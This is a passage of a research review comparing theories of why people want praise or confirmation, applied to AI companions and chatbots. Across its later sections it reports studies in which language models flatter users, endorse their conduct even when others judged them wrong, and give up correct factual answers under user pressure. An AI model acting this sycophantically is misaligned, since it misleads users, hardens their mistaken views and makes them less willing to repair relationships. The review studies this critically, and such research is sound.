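People also want their partners to change in ways the partners have not asked for. The psychologists Nickola Overall, of the University of Auckland, and James McNulty, of Florida State University, have studied how people try to bring about such changes. They distinguish direct from indirect communication, and cooperative from hostile. Suppose a man keeps forgetting to pay the electricity bill. His wife could say that the bill is late and suggest that they set up a reminder, which is direct and cooperative.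 She could tell him he is useless and must pay it today, which is direct and hostile. She could also remark that other people's husbands manage to pay their bills, which is indirect and hostile, or make a joke of it and hug him, which is indirect and cooperative.

Overall, Fletcher, Simpson and Sibley (2009) filmed 61 couples discussing things they wanted to change about each other, then asked both partners every three months for a year how much had changed. Straight after the discussion, the couples saw direct attempts, whether reasoned or hostile, as relatively unsuccessful, but these attempts predicted more change over the following year. Same-day ratings alone would therefore have undervalued the direct approach.

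Directness also has costs, which depend on how serious the problem is. In two studies of newlyweds, McNulty and Russell (2010) looked at spouses who blamed, commanded or rejected each other when discussing their problems. This behaviour predicted a steeper fall in satisfaction when the problems were minor, but more stable satisfaction when they were serious, apparently because those problems became less severe. Hostile hints and insinuations did not have this benefit.

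In a 2017 review of the research, Overall and McNulty concluded that direct opposition can help when a problem is serious and the partner can do something about it. It tends to do harm when the partner cannot change or is too insecure to respond well. Affection and reassurance work better for minor problems and those nobody can fix, but they can leave a serious problem unresolved.

None of these studies assigned spouses to be blunt. People may speak more directly to partners they know will listen, which could explain some of the later change. Even if directness causes change, the results don't support challenging people in general. The right response to the woman with the price list would depend on whether she had made one mistake or made one every week, and on how she was feeling that evening.

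### Why feeling understood is different

Feeling understood, or perceived partner responsiveness, does not require the other person to agree. A friend can see exactly why a woman wants to resign and still tell her to stay. If the friend agrees at once without asking why, the woman may feel less understood.

Praise does not reliably make people feel understood either. In Lackenbauer and colleagues' experiment, a more flattering graph did not make people feel better understood. They also describe a 1987 experiment by Swann, Griffin, Predmore and Gaines in which favourable feedback improved people's mood but left them feeling less understood. The study by Seih and colleagues suggests otherwise, since even American students with negative self-views embraced an admirer's ratings. Together, these results suggest that praise sometimes makes people feel understood but can also please them without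 doing so.

Agreement about what a person is like does seem to matter. The graphs that made people feel understood were those that matched their own view of their strengths and weaknesses. But agreeing that a woman is impatient is different from agreeing that she was right to shout at her sister. A listener can recognise what someone is like and how she feels, and still dispute her conclusion or disapprove of what she did.

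*Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (2024) distinguishes people's belief that their partner knows them from how well the partner actually knows them, and focuses on the belief. It suggests that feeling known may matter more for satisfaction than feeling that one knows one's partner. Someone could therefore be content with a partner who has misunderstood them, as long as they do not notice.

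In a paper published in 2018, Harry Reis, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, and three colleagues found signs that feeling understood and valued makes people less sure of themselves and more willing to listen. In Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, Reis describes three experiments in which they prompted some people to see those close to them as responsive. One method was to have people write about a time when someone close to them had been either responsive or unresponsive. Another was to have them list either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Two are easy to think of, but most people struggle to reach ten and may begin to wonder whether their partner appreciates them.

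People prompted to see their partners as responsive inflated themselves less. In the first experiment, students were more modest when they compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits. In the second, adults claimed less of the credit for 26 household chores. In the third, people saw the answers to 13 trivia questions before saying what they would have guessed, and those who felt understood were less inclined to claim they had known the answers all along. Reis and his colleagues also had students keep a diary for two weeks. On days when the people around them seemed more understanding and appreciative, the students described themselves as more open to opinions different from their own.

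Reis argues that people exaggerate their qualities partly to reassure themselves that others accept them, and need to do this less when they already feel accepted. However, the experiments he describes compare people who felt appreciated with people who had just been led to doubt that they were, so some of the difference may come from neglect making people defensive. Overrating oneself is also only an indirect sign of a closed mind, and the diary relied on students' own reports of how open they were.

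Newer studies measure openness within relationships more directly. *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility* (Davis, Lemay and colleagues, 2025), a study of 498 people, found that the same person was more willing to admit being wrong in some relationships than in others. Respect, care and safety in the relationship predicted this willingness. *Intellectual humility in romantic relationships* (Jongman-Sereno, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a study of 74 couples, found that couples in which the partners were more willing to accept that they might be wrong got on better. Both results are correlations, and people may find it easier to respect and feel safe with someone they rarely disagree with.

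### Partners who chose each other

Most of the couples in this research lived in the United States, Canada or New Zealand, nearly all were heterosexual, and many were students or newlyweds. How far the results hold elsewhere is uncertain, particularly for the value of blunt criticism, because cultures differ on how openly spouses should disagree.

The couples had also chosen each other, and either partner could leave, so a partner's opinion carries weight that the same words from someone else might lack. A husband's admiration means something to his wife partly because he has seen her lose her temper and forget appointments, and has stayed. His criticism is easier to bear for the same reason. Lackenbauer and colleagues assigned the graphs at random, but every participant believed that the ratings came from someone who had already chosen to be with them.

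## What the theories predict for AI companions, and the direct tests

A husband hears how his wife describes herself and also sees how she behaves, but an AI companion usually has only what its user says about herself. Unlike a husband, the companion doesn't leave, its user can decide what it is like, and its praise takes no effort. Some of these differences make people more likely to want praise from a companion, and others make them more likely to want confirmation.

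### What changes when the partner is an AI

Among couples, having a partner confirm one's view of oneself seems to matter more when there is little reason to fear rejection. An AI companion does not leave its user because of her faults. Self-verification theory therefore predicts that a woman with a low opinion of herself will seek confirmation of that opinion more freely from an AI companion than from a man she has just started dating.

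The formula given earlier allows a rough estimate of how much the risk of rejection could matter. A person starts to prefer criticism when her self-view falls below −b/d, where b is the general preference for praise and d is the strength of self-verification. If Kwang and Swann's average correlations stand in for b and d, the switch in high-risk relationships comes at −.31/.08, nearly four standard deviations below the average self-view, where hardly anyone falls. In low-risk relationships it comes at −.05/.19, about a quarter of a standard deviation below average, and about 40% of people fall below that. The low-risk figures come from only five studies, so they are too uncertain to predict that 40% of users would want criticism. But the calculation shows that feeling safe from rejection could change which motive is stronger.

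AI companions do sometimes disappear. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied 22,374 posts from a Reddit forum for Character.AI users in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*. They quote one user who sobbed because the creator of a favourite character had deleted their account. Losing a companion this way hurts, but it is not a judgement on the user.

Constant warmth might also unsettle some people. Hoplock (2018) describes an experiment by Stinson and colleagues in which people with high self-esteem felt surer of who they were after meeting someone warm, while people with low self-esteem felt surer after meeting someone cold and aloof. If the same holds for AI, an always affectionate companion gives people with low self-esteem another reason to look for a less flattering reply.

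Being able to write the companion's character strengthens whichever motive a user already has. A user who wants confirmation no longer needs to find someone who agrees with her, and one who wants praise can write a character that gives it. But if she has written "you admire me" into the character's description, she has little reason to be impressed when it expresses admiration.

People do seem to feel closer to a companion they helped design. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 Americans chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some designed a picture for it by describing what they wanted, some picked a ready-made one, and the rest had none. Those who designed the picture reported more rapport, though which group people were in explained only about 4% of the variation. The participants also designed only the companion's picture, which is very different from deciding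 its opinion of them.

An AI companion's only information about a user is what she types, so she can easily dismiss its praise. This pushes people with negative self-views away from flattery. It also makes the companion's agreement with those views less convincing, since a companion that agrees a user is disorganised may only be repeating what she told it.

Users may also give little weight to praise that a companion gives freely. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice, quotes participants who found them "pandering" and "too pro-me". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people. People without friends may therefore still value praise that people with many friends would discount.

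*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper, argues that people with low self-esteem are especially likely to overvalue an AI system's validation and treat it as proof of their worth. Self-verification theory, by contrast, implies that they will find the same validation hard to believe. Both predictions could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

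### The predictions side by side

Suppose two women tell an AI companion about the same wrong price list. One thinks she is good at her job and the other thinks she is bad at hers. A flattering reply tells each woman she is excellent, a confirming reply agrees with her opinion of herself, and a challenging reply questions that opinion.

| Her view of her work | Reply | Self-enhancement predicts | Self-verification predicts |
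|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Flattering | She likes it | She likes it, unless it goes well beyond her own view |
| Positive | Confirming | She likes it | She likes it |
| Positive | Challenging | She dislikes it | She dislikes it |
| Negative | Flattering | She likes it | She doubts it and feels misunderstood |
| Negative | Confirming | She dislikes it | She believes it and feels known |
| Negative | Challenging | She quite likes it, because it suggests she is better than she thinks | She resists it, though less than flattery |

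Apart from excessive praise, the theories' predictions differ only in the last three rows. Most ordinary users think well of themselves, so both theories predict that a study of them would find a preference for agreeable replies. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a majority chose the sycophantic AI over the neutral and challenging ones, is therefore compatible with both.

The prediction about challenging replies depends on how the companion words them. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examines AI systems that help people restate their negative thoughts. Users often picked apart and dismissed suggestions that did not sound like them. The researchers use self-verification theory to explain why a suggestion needs to fit the user's values and feel attainable. They distinguish fitting a suggestion to the user from sycophancy, which here would mean going along with the negative thought.

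### Chatbots that resemble their users

The experiments that come closest to testing these predictions vary how much a chatbot resembles the person talking to it. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, each with about 100 people. Participants had a short written conversation with each of two versions of an OpenAI model, named Pat and Alex, and knew that both were AI. They then rated six statements about each version, such as "I felt that they understood me" and "I would chat with them again", from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged these ratings to measure affiliation, or how close the person felt to the chatbot.

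In the first experiment, the researchers made one version of the model speak like an anxious person and another like a calm one by writing answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire into its instructions. Among the 89 people in the analysis, the calm version was more popular overall, averaging 0.61 against −0.20, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (d). But the more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (d = 0.63, converted from a correlation). Their anxiety had no detectable effect on how close they felt to the calm version (d = −0.21), and the difference between these two associations was statistically significant (d = 0.57).

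Anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than calm people did, but that doesn't mean they felt closer to it than to the calm chatbot. The pattern resembles the one in research on feedback, where most people prefer the pleasant option, but some prefer it less strongly than others.

People also wrote more negative messages to the anxious version of the chatbot (d = 0.50), and this difference was larger among more anxious people. A companion that matches an anxious user's mood might therefore make her feel less alone but keep her talking about her worries.

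The second experiment, with 97 people in the analysis, compared an extroverted chatbot with an introverted one. Neither was reliably more popular. More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted version (d = 0.58), but introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extroverts did (d = 0.04). The contrast was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain (d = 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.87). Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a short chat than worry or enthusiasm.

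The researchers registered their prediction for the third experiment in advance. They gave 100 people a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They built two chatbots for each person, one with the same profile and one with its exact opposite. For example, a sociable, easy-going and untidy person would get one chatbot like that and another that was withdrawn, quarrelsome and neat.

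People felt closer to the chatbot that mirrored them than to its inverse (d = 0.57, interval 0.36 to 0.78), and the effect was larger when the two profiles were further apart. Overall, 64% felt closer to the mirror. The other 36% either felt closer to the inverse or rated the two equally, and no personality trait predicted who was in this group.

A simpler explanation for much of this effect is that people like pleasant chatbots. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so a chatbot with the opposite personality is usually unpleasant. The mirror chatbots wrote many more positive messages than the inverse ones (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74). Agreeable people also preferred their mirror more strongly, which fits this explanation. The anxiety experiment is better evidence for an effect of similarity because its matching chatbot was the less pleasant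 one.

The conversations were also brief, so the experiments cannot show whether the closeness lasts. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* states that a fellowship from OneReach.ai, a company with a conversational AI platform, provided the research tools. One of the researchers lists the company as an affiliation.

### Weaker evidence from other experiments

A team at Northeastern University led by Smit Desai found less support for similarity. In *Vibe Check* (2025), 150 American adults spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot. The chatbot was set to low, medium or high on all five personality traits, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. People rated the medium version above the low one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and above the high one on intelligence and likeability. One participant compared the high version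 to "a teenage cheerleader", which suggests that people can find an AI system's enthusiasm excessive even in a practical task like planning a trip.

People whose personality was closer to their chatbot's rated it more highly, with correlations between .23 and .30. But the medium version was both the best liked and the closest to most people's own personality. Once the researchers accounted for which version people had used, similarity explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in any rating, and the evidence for that was borderline. Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* therefore overstates the finding. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so nobody chose between chatbots.

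Copying a user's writing style can backfire. In Brandt and Wang's experiment, half the chatbots adjusted their style to the user's with each message, while the others kept a steady style. Users were less satisfied with the chatbots that adjusted (d = 0.35) and rated them as less adaptive (d = 0.48). Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts made the chatbot seem incoherent. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested mental health support chatbots modelled on their own users. Some participants said the likeness made them more open to advice, but the gains in motivation and acceptance were not statistically significant.

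### Why liking similarity is not self-verification

Similarity is about whether the companion's personality resembles the user's, whereas self-verification is about whether it describes users as they see themselves. A companion can do one without the other. For example, an anxious chatbot might tell an anxious woman that she seems remarkably calm, while a calm one might agree that she worries too much. Self-verification theory predicts that she will feel that the calm one understands her better.

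Castiello and colleagues instructed their chatbots to talk like a friend and show interest, but did not have them judge the user, so their results cannot show which judgement people would have preferred. But in the anxiety experiment, the effect came partly from anxious people's sense that the anxious chatbot understood them. People may assume that someone who resembles them also sees them as they see themselves. If so, a similar companion would seem to confirm a user's self-view without mentioning it.

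Similarity can also result from the conversation. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues had 92 Americans rate themselves on 20 traits before and after a chat with GPT-4o, and had the model rate itself on the same traits. The chats averaged nine minutes. Among people who discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, the average gap between their ratings and the model's shrank from about 21 to 19 points per trait on a 100-point scale. The gap did not change significantly among people who discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. In the personal group, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

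This shift is at most weak evidence against self-verification theory, which holds that people resist changes to their self-views. It was small, and the conversations mentioned the traits in only 13 of 1,919 turns, so people had almost nothing to resist. They may also have felt better about themselves after a pleasant chat. *Vibe Check* reports that GPT-4o scores near the top of the scale for agreeableness and openness, so people who start to see themselves more favourably will often move closer to its scores.

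Li and colleagues' finding also complicates the first two experiments by Castiello and colleagues, which measured participants' anxiety and extroversion after the conversations. Someone who got on well with the anxious chatbot may have described herself as more anxious as a result. The third experiment avoided this problem by measuring personality before the conversations.

### How users correct their companions

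Outside the laboratory, users put considerable effort into getting companions to represent them accurately. Ma and colleagues interpret this through communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey's identity negotiation theory, which holds that people use communication to establish who they are, and feel secure and valued when others accept that identity.

Character.AI users write a description of themselves as well as one of the character, and object when the character ignores either. One user had specified that the character was the shorter of the two, but it kept towering over them. Another added "I have blood and bones and organs" to their description because characters kept calling them an AI. Users edit a character's replies, delete messages or ask for new ones until the replies fit the descriptions. Much of what they defend is fictional, which limits the resemblance to Swann's participants,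 who tried to correct people with a mistaken impression of them. For example, a user who plays a dragon isn't protecting a self-view when she objects that the character forgot her wings.

Others use the fiction to try out an identity that few people around them know about. One user already had doubts about their gender, asked characters to use he/him pronouns, and realised they were trans. The characters confirmed something the user was only beginning to believe, so they were more like a partner who affirms someone's ideal self than one who repeats a settled opinion.

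Ma and colleagues also describe a case in which a companion voiced a user's negative self-view. The user was acting out a story about a partner who had cheated and wanted to make amends. The character told the user that they "just weren't enough for me", and the user began to cry and attributed this to low self-esteem. This doesn't refute self-verification theory, because people can seek criticism that upsets them, and this user had not asked for it. The character also rejected the user, which can hurt even though a companion cannot leave, and people with negative self-views seem to want criticism least when it comes with rejection.

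Users responded better to acceptance. Another user said that characters were always supportive when told about some weight gain, and called the user's curves beautiful. Participants in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) likewise said their companions validated their thoughts and feelings. One had grown more confident but could not tell whether this came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through problems. Another said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words had clarified their views. That benefit might come from explaining oneself, whatever the companion replies.

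These accounts show that users care how a companion sees them, but they cannot show which motive is stronger. Forum posts come from people keen enough to write about their companions, and these users rarely reveal how they saw themselves beforehand.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured people's self-esteem or depression and then let them choose between a flattering chatbot and a confirming one. Some studies come close. For example, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* measured self-esteem, but as a possible result of talking to a friendly AI rather than as a predictor of which AI people would choose.

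A decisive experiment would begin by asking several hundred people how good they are at something specific, such as their job, and how sure they are of that answer. The researchers would also measure overall self-esteem and depression. They would do all this at least a week before anyone talked to a chatbot, so that the conversations could not influence the answers. They would then invite back people with clearly positive and clearly negative views of their ability.

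Each person would describe a recent setback at work to two unlabelled chatbots in random order. One would give a favourable opinion of the person's ability and the other an unfavourable one. People with negative self-views would be choosing between flattery and confirmation, while people with positive self-views, who serve as a baseline, would be choosing between confirmation and criticism. Independent raters would need to check that the two chatbots were equally warm and attentive, so that participants could not choose based on warmth or attentiveness. A third chatbot could acknowledge the person's feelings without judging their ability, to test whether people want their ability judged at all.

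Participants would then choose one chatbot for another ten minutes of conversation, and rate each on its accuracy, how it made them feel and how well it seemed to understand them. If most people with negative self-views chose the critical chatbot, self-verification would extend to AI companions. If they chose the favourable one as often as confident people did, self-enhancement would be the better explanation. If most of them chose the favourable one, but fewer than among confident people, both motives would influence the choice, self-enhancement more strongly. If 35% of one group and 50% of the other chose the critical chatbot, the study would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

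The unfavourable opinion would have to be mild and concern a single skill. The researchers should exclude anyone at risk of self-harm and explain the study's purpose to participants afterwards.

Two additions would test what is special about AI. The researchers could tell half the participants that a person was typing the replies, to see whether praise counts for less when people think it comes from a machine. They could also ask participants to write their own companion's instructions before meeting it. Self-verification theory predicts that people with negative self-views will ask for a less admiring companion.

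## What people choose after one conversation

Several teams have tested whether people prefer an AI that takes their side, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate flattery from confirmation. Participants usually described a quarrel, a dilemma or a political opinion, discussed it once with a chatbot, and then rated the chatbot or picked one of several. Any agreement was about what participants had done or thought, and only indirectly about their character.

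### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how much approval people already get from AI. They gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether they were in the wrong. In every post selected, readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

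One person asked if it was all right that they had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the most popular human answer was that the park has no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

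Cheng and colleagues' headline figure, that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people approved of what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did on these requests. A relative increase of 49% would have put them at only 58%.

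The 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets of text, 48, 51 and 47. Only the 48 is an informative comparison with people. The models sided with 51% of the forum writers, but the researchers had chosen posts for which the human figure would be zero. The 47% for harmful acts is only the models' own rate of approval. Results also varied widely between models, with Gemini siding with 18% of the forum writers and Qwen, a Chinese model, with 79%.

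The gap on requests for advice was calculated only from replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027. Roughly a quarter of that model's replies approved outright, about 4% disapproved, and the rest did neither. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern and that the human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies. Friends might well be more approving than either.

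### Approval in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined they had written one of four forum posts, then read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a past dispute of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove of the person's conduct.

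People who discussed their own dispute with the approving AI were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had the disapproving AI. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger in imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for conviction and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an approving one.

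People also liked the approving AI more. In the live chats, they rated it 0.46 points higher for the quality of its replies and 0.61 points higher for how likely they were to use it again, and they trusted it more. These differences are modest, since the confidence intervals imply that each is about 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who talked to the approving AI would be keener to return than one who talked to the disapproving AI a little under 60% of the time. The disapproving AI still averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it sided against the people who rated it.

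The alternative to the approving AI was harsh. According to the preprint, it was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Approval was sycophantic in the imagined disputes because forum readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats. Some of the people who disliked the disapproving AI may therefore have had good reason to.

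Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used conflict scenarios to compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people with the sycophantic AI blamed the other person in the conflict no more than those with the neutral AI did, and considered that person's perspective just as much. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from their disapproving AI making people feel guilty. But if people take neutral replies as approval, both groups in the additional study may have felt approved of, which would also explain why they did not differ.

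One of the imagined-dispute experiments tested whether approval has less effect when people think it comes from an AI. Cheng and colleagues told half of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more and were more inclined to return for advice, but approval affected their sense of being in the right about equally in both groups. Participants often called the approving AI objective, fair or honest, and the preprint reports that they used such terms about as often for the disapproving AI. Agreement doesn't seem to make people suspicious, at least when it concerns their conduct and they hear it once.

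### Choosing between three chatbots

Most participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments used only one version of the AI, so they could not compare versions. Ibrahim and colleagues' 500 participants had three exchanges with each of three versions, about a situation in their own lives. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI (95% confidence interval about 50% to 59%). The reported test statistic implies that the other two versions got 25% and 20%, but not which got which. The sycophantic AI was by far the most popular of the three, but nearly half of the participants preferred another version.

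People who picked the sycophantic AI felt best understood by it, and they were more likely than those who picked the challenging AI to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

This suggests that many people chose the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, and that agreeing with them was one way it did so. But the neutral AI may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers used a second pass to strip validation from its replies. That pass could easily have removed sentences such as "What a horrible afternoon", which acknowledge a feeling without taking a side. The sycophantic AI may have acknowledged people's feelings most often, and some participants may have chosen it for that reason and only tolerated the agreement.

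Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, according to Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). One chatbot validated their view, one disputed it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings and no instruction to be neutral. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further.

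People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more only because they have to defend themselves. Lee also points out that the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Still, the result shows that people can find a conversation useful without wanting to repeat it, and a single rating would combine those two judgments.

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and how deeply people engaged with their problem. An experiment with about 146 people per chatbot would often fail to detect a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so their effects may still differ. But the finding fits those of Cheng and colleagues, who checked that their approving AI endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial models did.

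The part of agreement that people enjoy may not be the part that most changes their opinions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, each with roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people discussing political issues with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet participants regarded these chatbots as unbiased. In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts while others only validated or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts hardened people's attitudes, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

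### When more agreement gains nothing

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to test whether people like an AI more the more it agrees with them. They instructed an objective version to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate. They told a mildly sycophantic version to look for reasons to support the user but allowed it to gently raise concerns, and they told a strongly sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The fourth version had no special instructions.

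Naveed and Fain first ran automated tests on each version. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with it. The last two columns below show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

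| Version | Replies that validated the user | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective AI as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the default. But neither sycophantic version did detectably better than the default, even though the strongly sycophantic one gave in on nearly every factual question. People seem to reward agreement up to a point and to be indifferent to any more of it.

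Only about 50 people used each version, so a larger experiment might find a small benefit from extra agreement. The default version also averaged 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a more sycophantic version to score higher. The factual tests were separate from the conversations, so people did not see the models abandon correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show that people like an AI that tells them falsehoods.

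Participants' confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective AI, compared with 4% for the default, although the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop could explain some of the poor ratings. It could also be a sign of a good discussion, since people who hear a strong argument against their position for the first time should become less sure of it.

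Objective feedback had no visible benefit in a second experiment, which tested a practical writing task. The 198 participants wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions of the AI. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but automated grading showed no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain suggest that the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

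Agreement can make people trust a chatbot less. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's friendliness and its agreement separately. Agreement raised trust in a less friendly chatbot but lowered trust in a friendly one, because it made the friendly one seem less genuine. One result from Cheng and colleagues points in a similar direction. They presented the same replies to imagined disputes either in a machine-like style or in the tone of a close friend. Their estimates imply that approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded machine-like and hardly at all when it sounded like a friend. That difference was only just significant, and no other rating showed a reliable difference. Most AI companions are already warm, so extra agreement may earn them less trust than it would earn a less friendly assistant.

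### The manner of disagreement

People may dislike a challenging AI because it disagrees with them or because of how it disagrees. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two, because their instructions changed the AI's tone along with its willingness to agree.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) varied how a chatbot disagreed with people. They asked 158 people to imagine planning something inadvisable, such as ordering a burger and fries, and to tell the chatbot about it. The chatbot always recommended something better. A direct version said "You should not eat" the meal and named an alternative. A polite version asked whether the person had considered something healthier. A third version made a disapproving remark as if by accident, then corrected itself and made a gentler suggestion.

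The direct version provoked more reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to limit their freedom, and made participants less willing to follow the advice. The polite version provoked less reactance and was generally the most persuasive, but participants found it dull. The version with the slips was more persuasive than the direct one and more amusing than the polite one, but it also provoked some reactance. Participants stated their intentions by pressing a button with a prewritten message, so they had little reason to defend them. Someone who has just told a chatbot why she is leaving her husband would probably react more strongly to bluntness.

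Supportive disagreement can moderate people's views on subjects they care about. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed their most deeply held political views with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third did that but also paraphrased what people said and asked questions. People who talked to the third version ended up with less extreme views, felt less hostile to those who disagreed with them, and showed more intellectual humility. The experiments do not establish that anyone would choose such a chatbot over one that agreed with them.

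The challenging versions in the other experiments were mostly less considerate. Despite the shared instructions on tone, Ibrahim and colleagues inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asked the challenging AI to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. This role is closer to an examiner's than a friend's. People can usually assume that a friend is on their side, but they have no reason to assume this of an unfamiliar chatbot after three exchanges. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic AI therefore preferred it to bland neutrality and to fault-finding. Fewer might have preferred it to an AI that first showed it had understood them and then disagreed.

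The experiments also mostly involve challenges that make the user look worse. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving AI condemned people's behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging AI looked for errors in their thinking. But the woman who sent out the wrong price list claims she is bad at her job, so challenging her could be kind. People who reject an AI that says they treated their sister badly might welcome one that says they are being too hard on themselves. The experiments did not compare people by self-view, so they cannot show whether people with negative self-views would resist even this kind of challenge.

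### From a short chat to a lasting preference

Participants gave up nothing by choosing an agreeable AI and did not have to keep using it. The chatbots were new to them, and their answers about returning described only what they intended to do. Naveed and Fain recorded one actual behaviour, the number of exchanges in each discussion. People averaged 3.6 exchanges with the objective AI and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, which is not a significant difference. But each discussion was limited to seven exchanges, so these averages are weak evidence of whether people would use the objective AI for months.

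Quick choices may also favour praise, as they did among people with negative self-views in the experiments that Hixon and Swann discuss. People who have just described a personal problem to three chatbots in a row have had little time to weigh the replies, though they are not rushed in the same way. Some might find an agreeable reply less convincing the next day.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. If ordinary chatbots already agree with people most of the time, a sycophantic version may seem normal and an objective one oddly cold. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held after accounting for people's familiarity with AI, so this is probably not the whole explanation. But nobody in these experiments had spent years with AI systems that disagreed with them, so we can't tell from the results what such people would prefer.

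People may also want different things from an AI on different occasions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants which AI they most wanted to keep talking to, and that question favours pleasant AIs. If the question had been which AI to consult before leaving a job, more people might have picked the one they considered most objective. Hall and Hart's participants felt they learned more from a chatbot they liked less, and someone making a decision could reasonably choose that chatbot.

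## How people use AI companions and what they say they value

In the experiments, researchers chose the chatbots and set how agreeable each one was. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own companion, change its personality if they dislike it, and stop using it when they want to. These choices have more at stake but are harder to interpret, because a companion that agrees with its user is usually also inexpensive, available at any hour and unlikely to tell others what the user says.

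### Why people start

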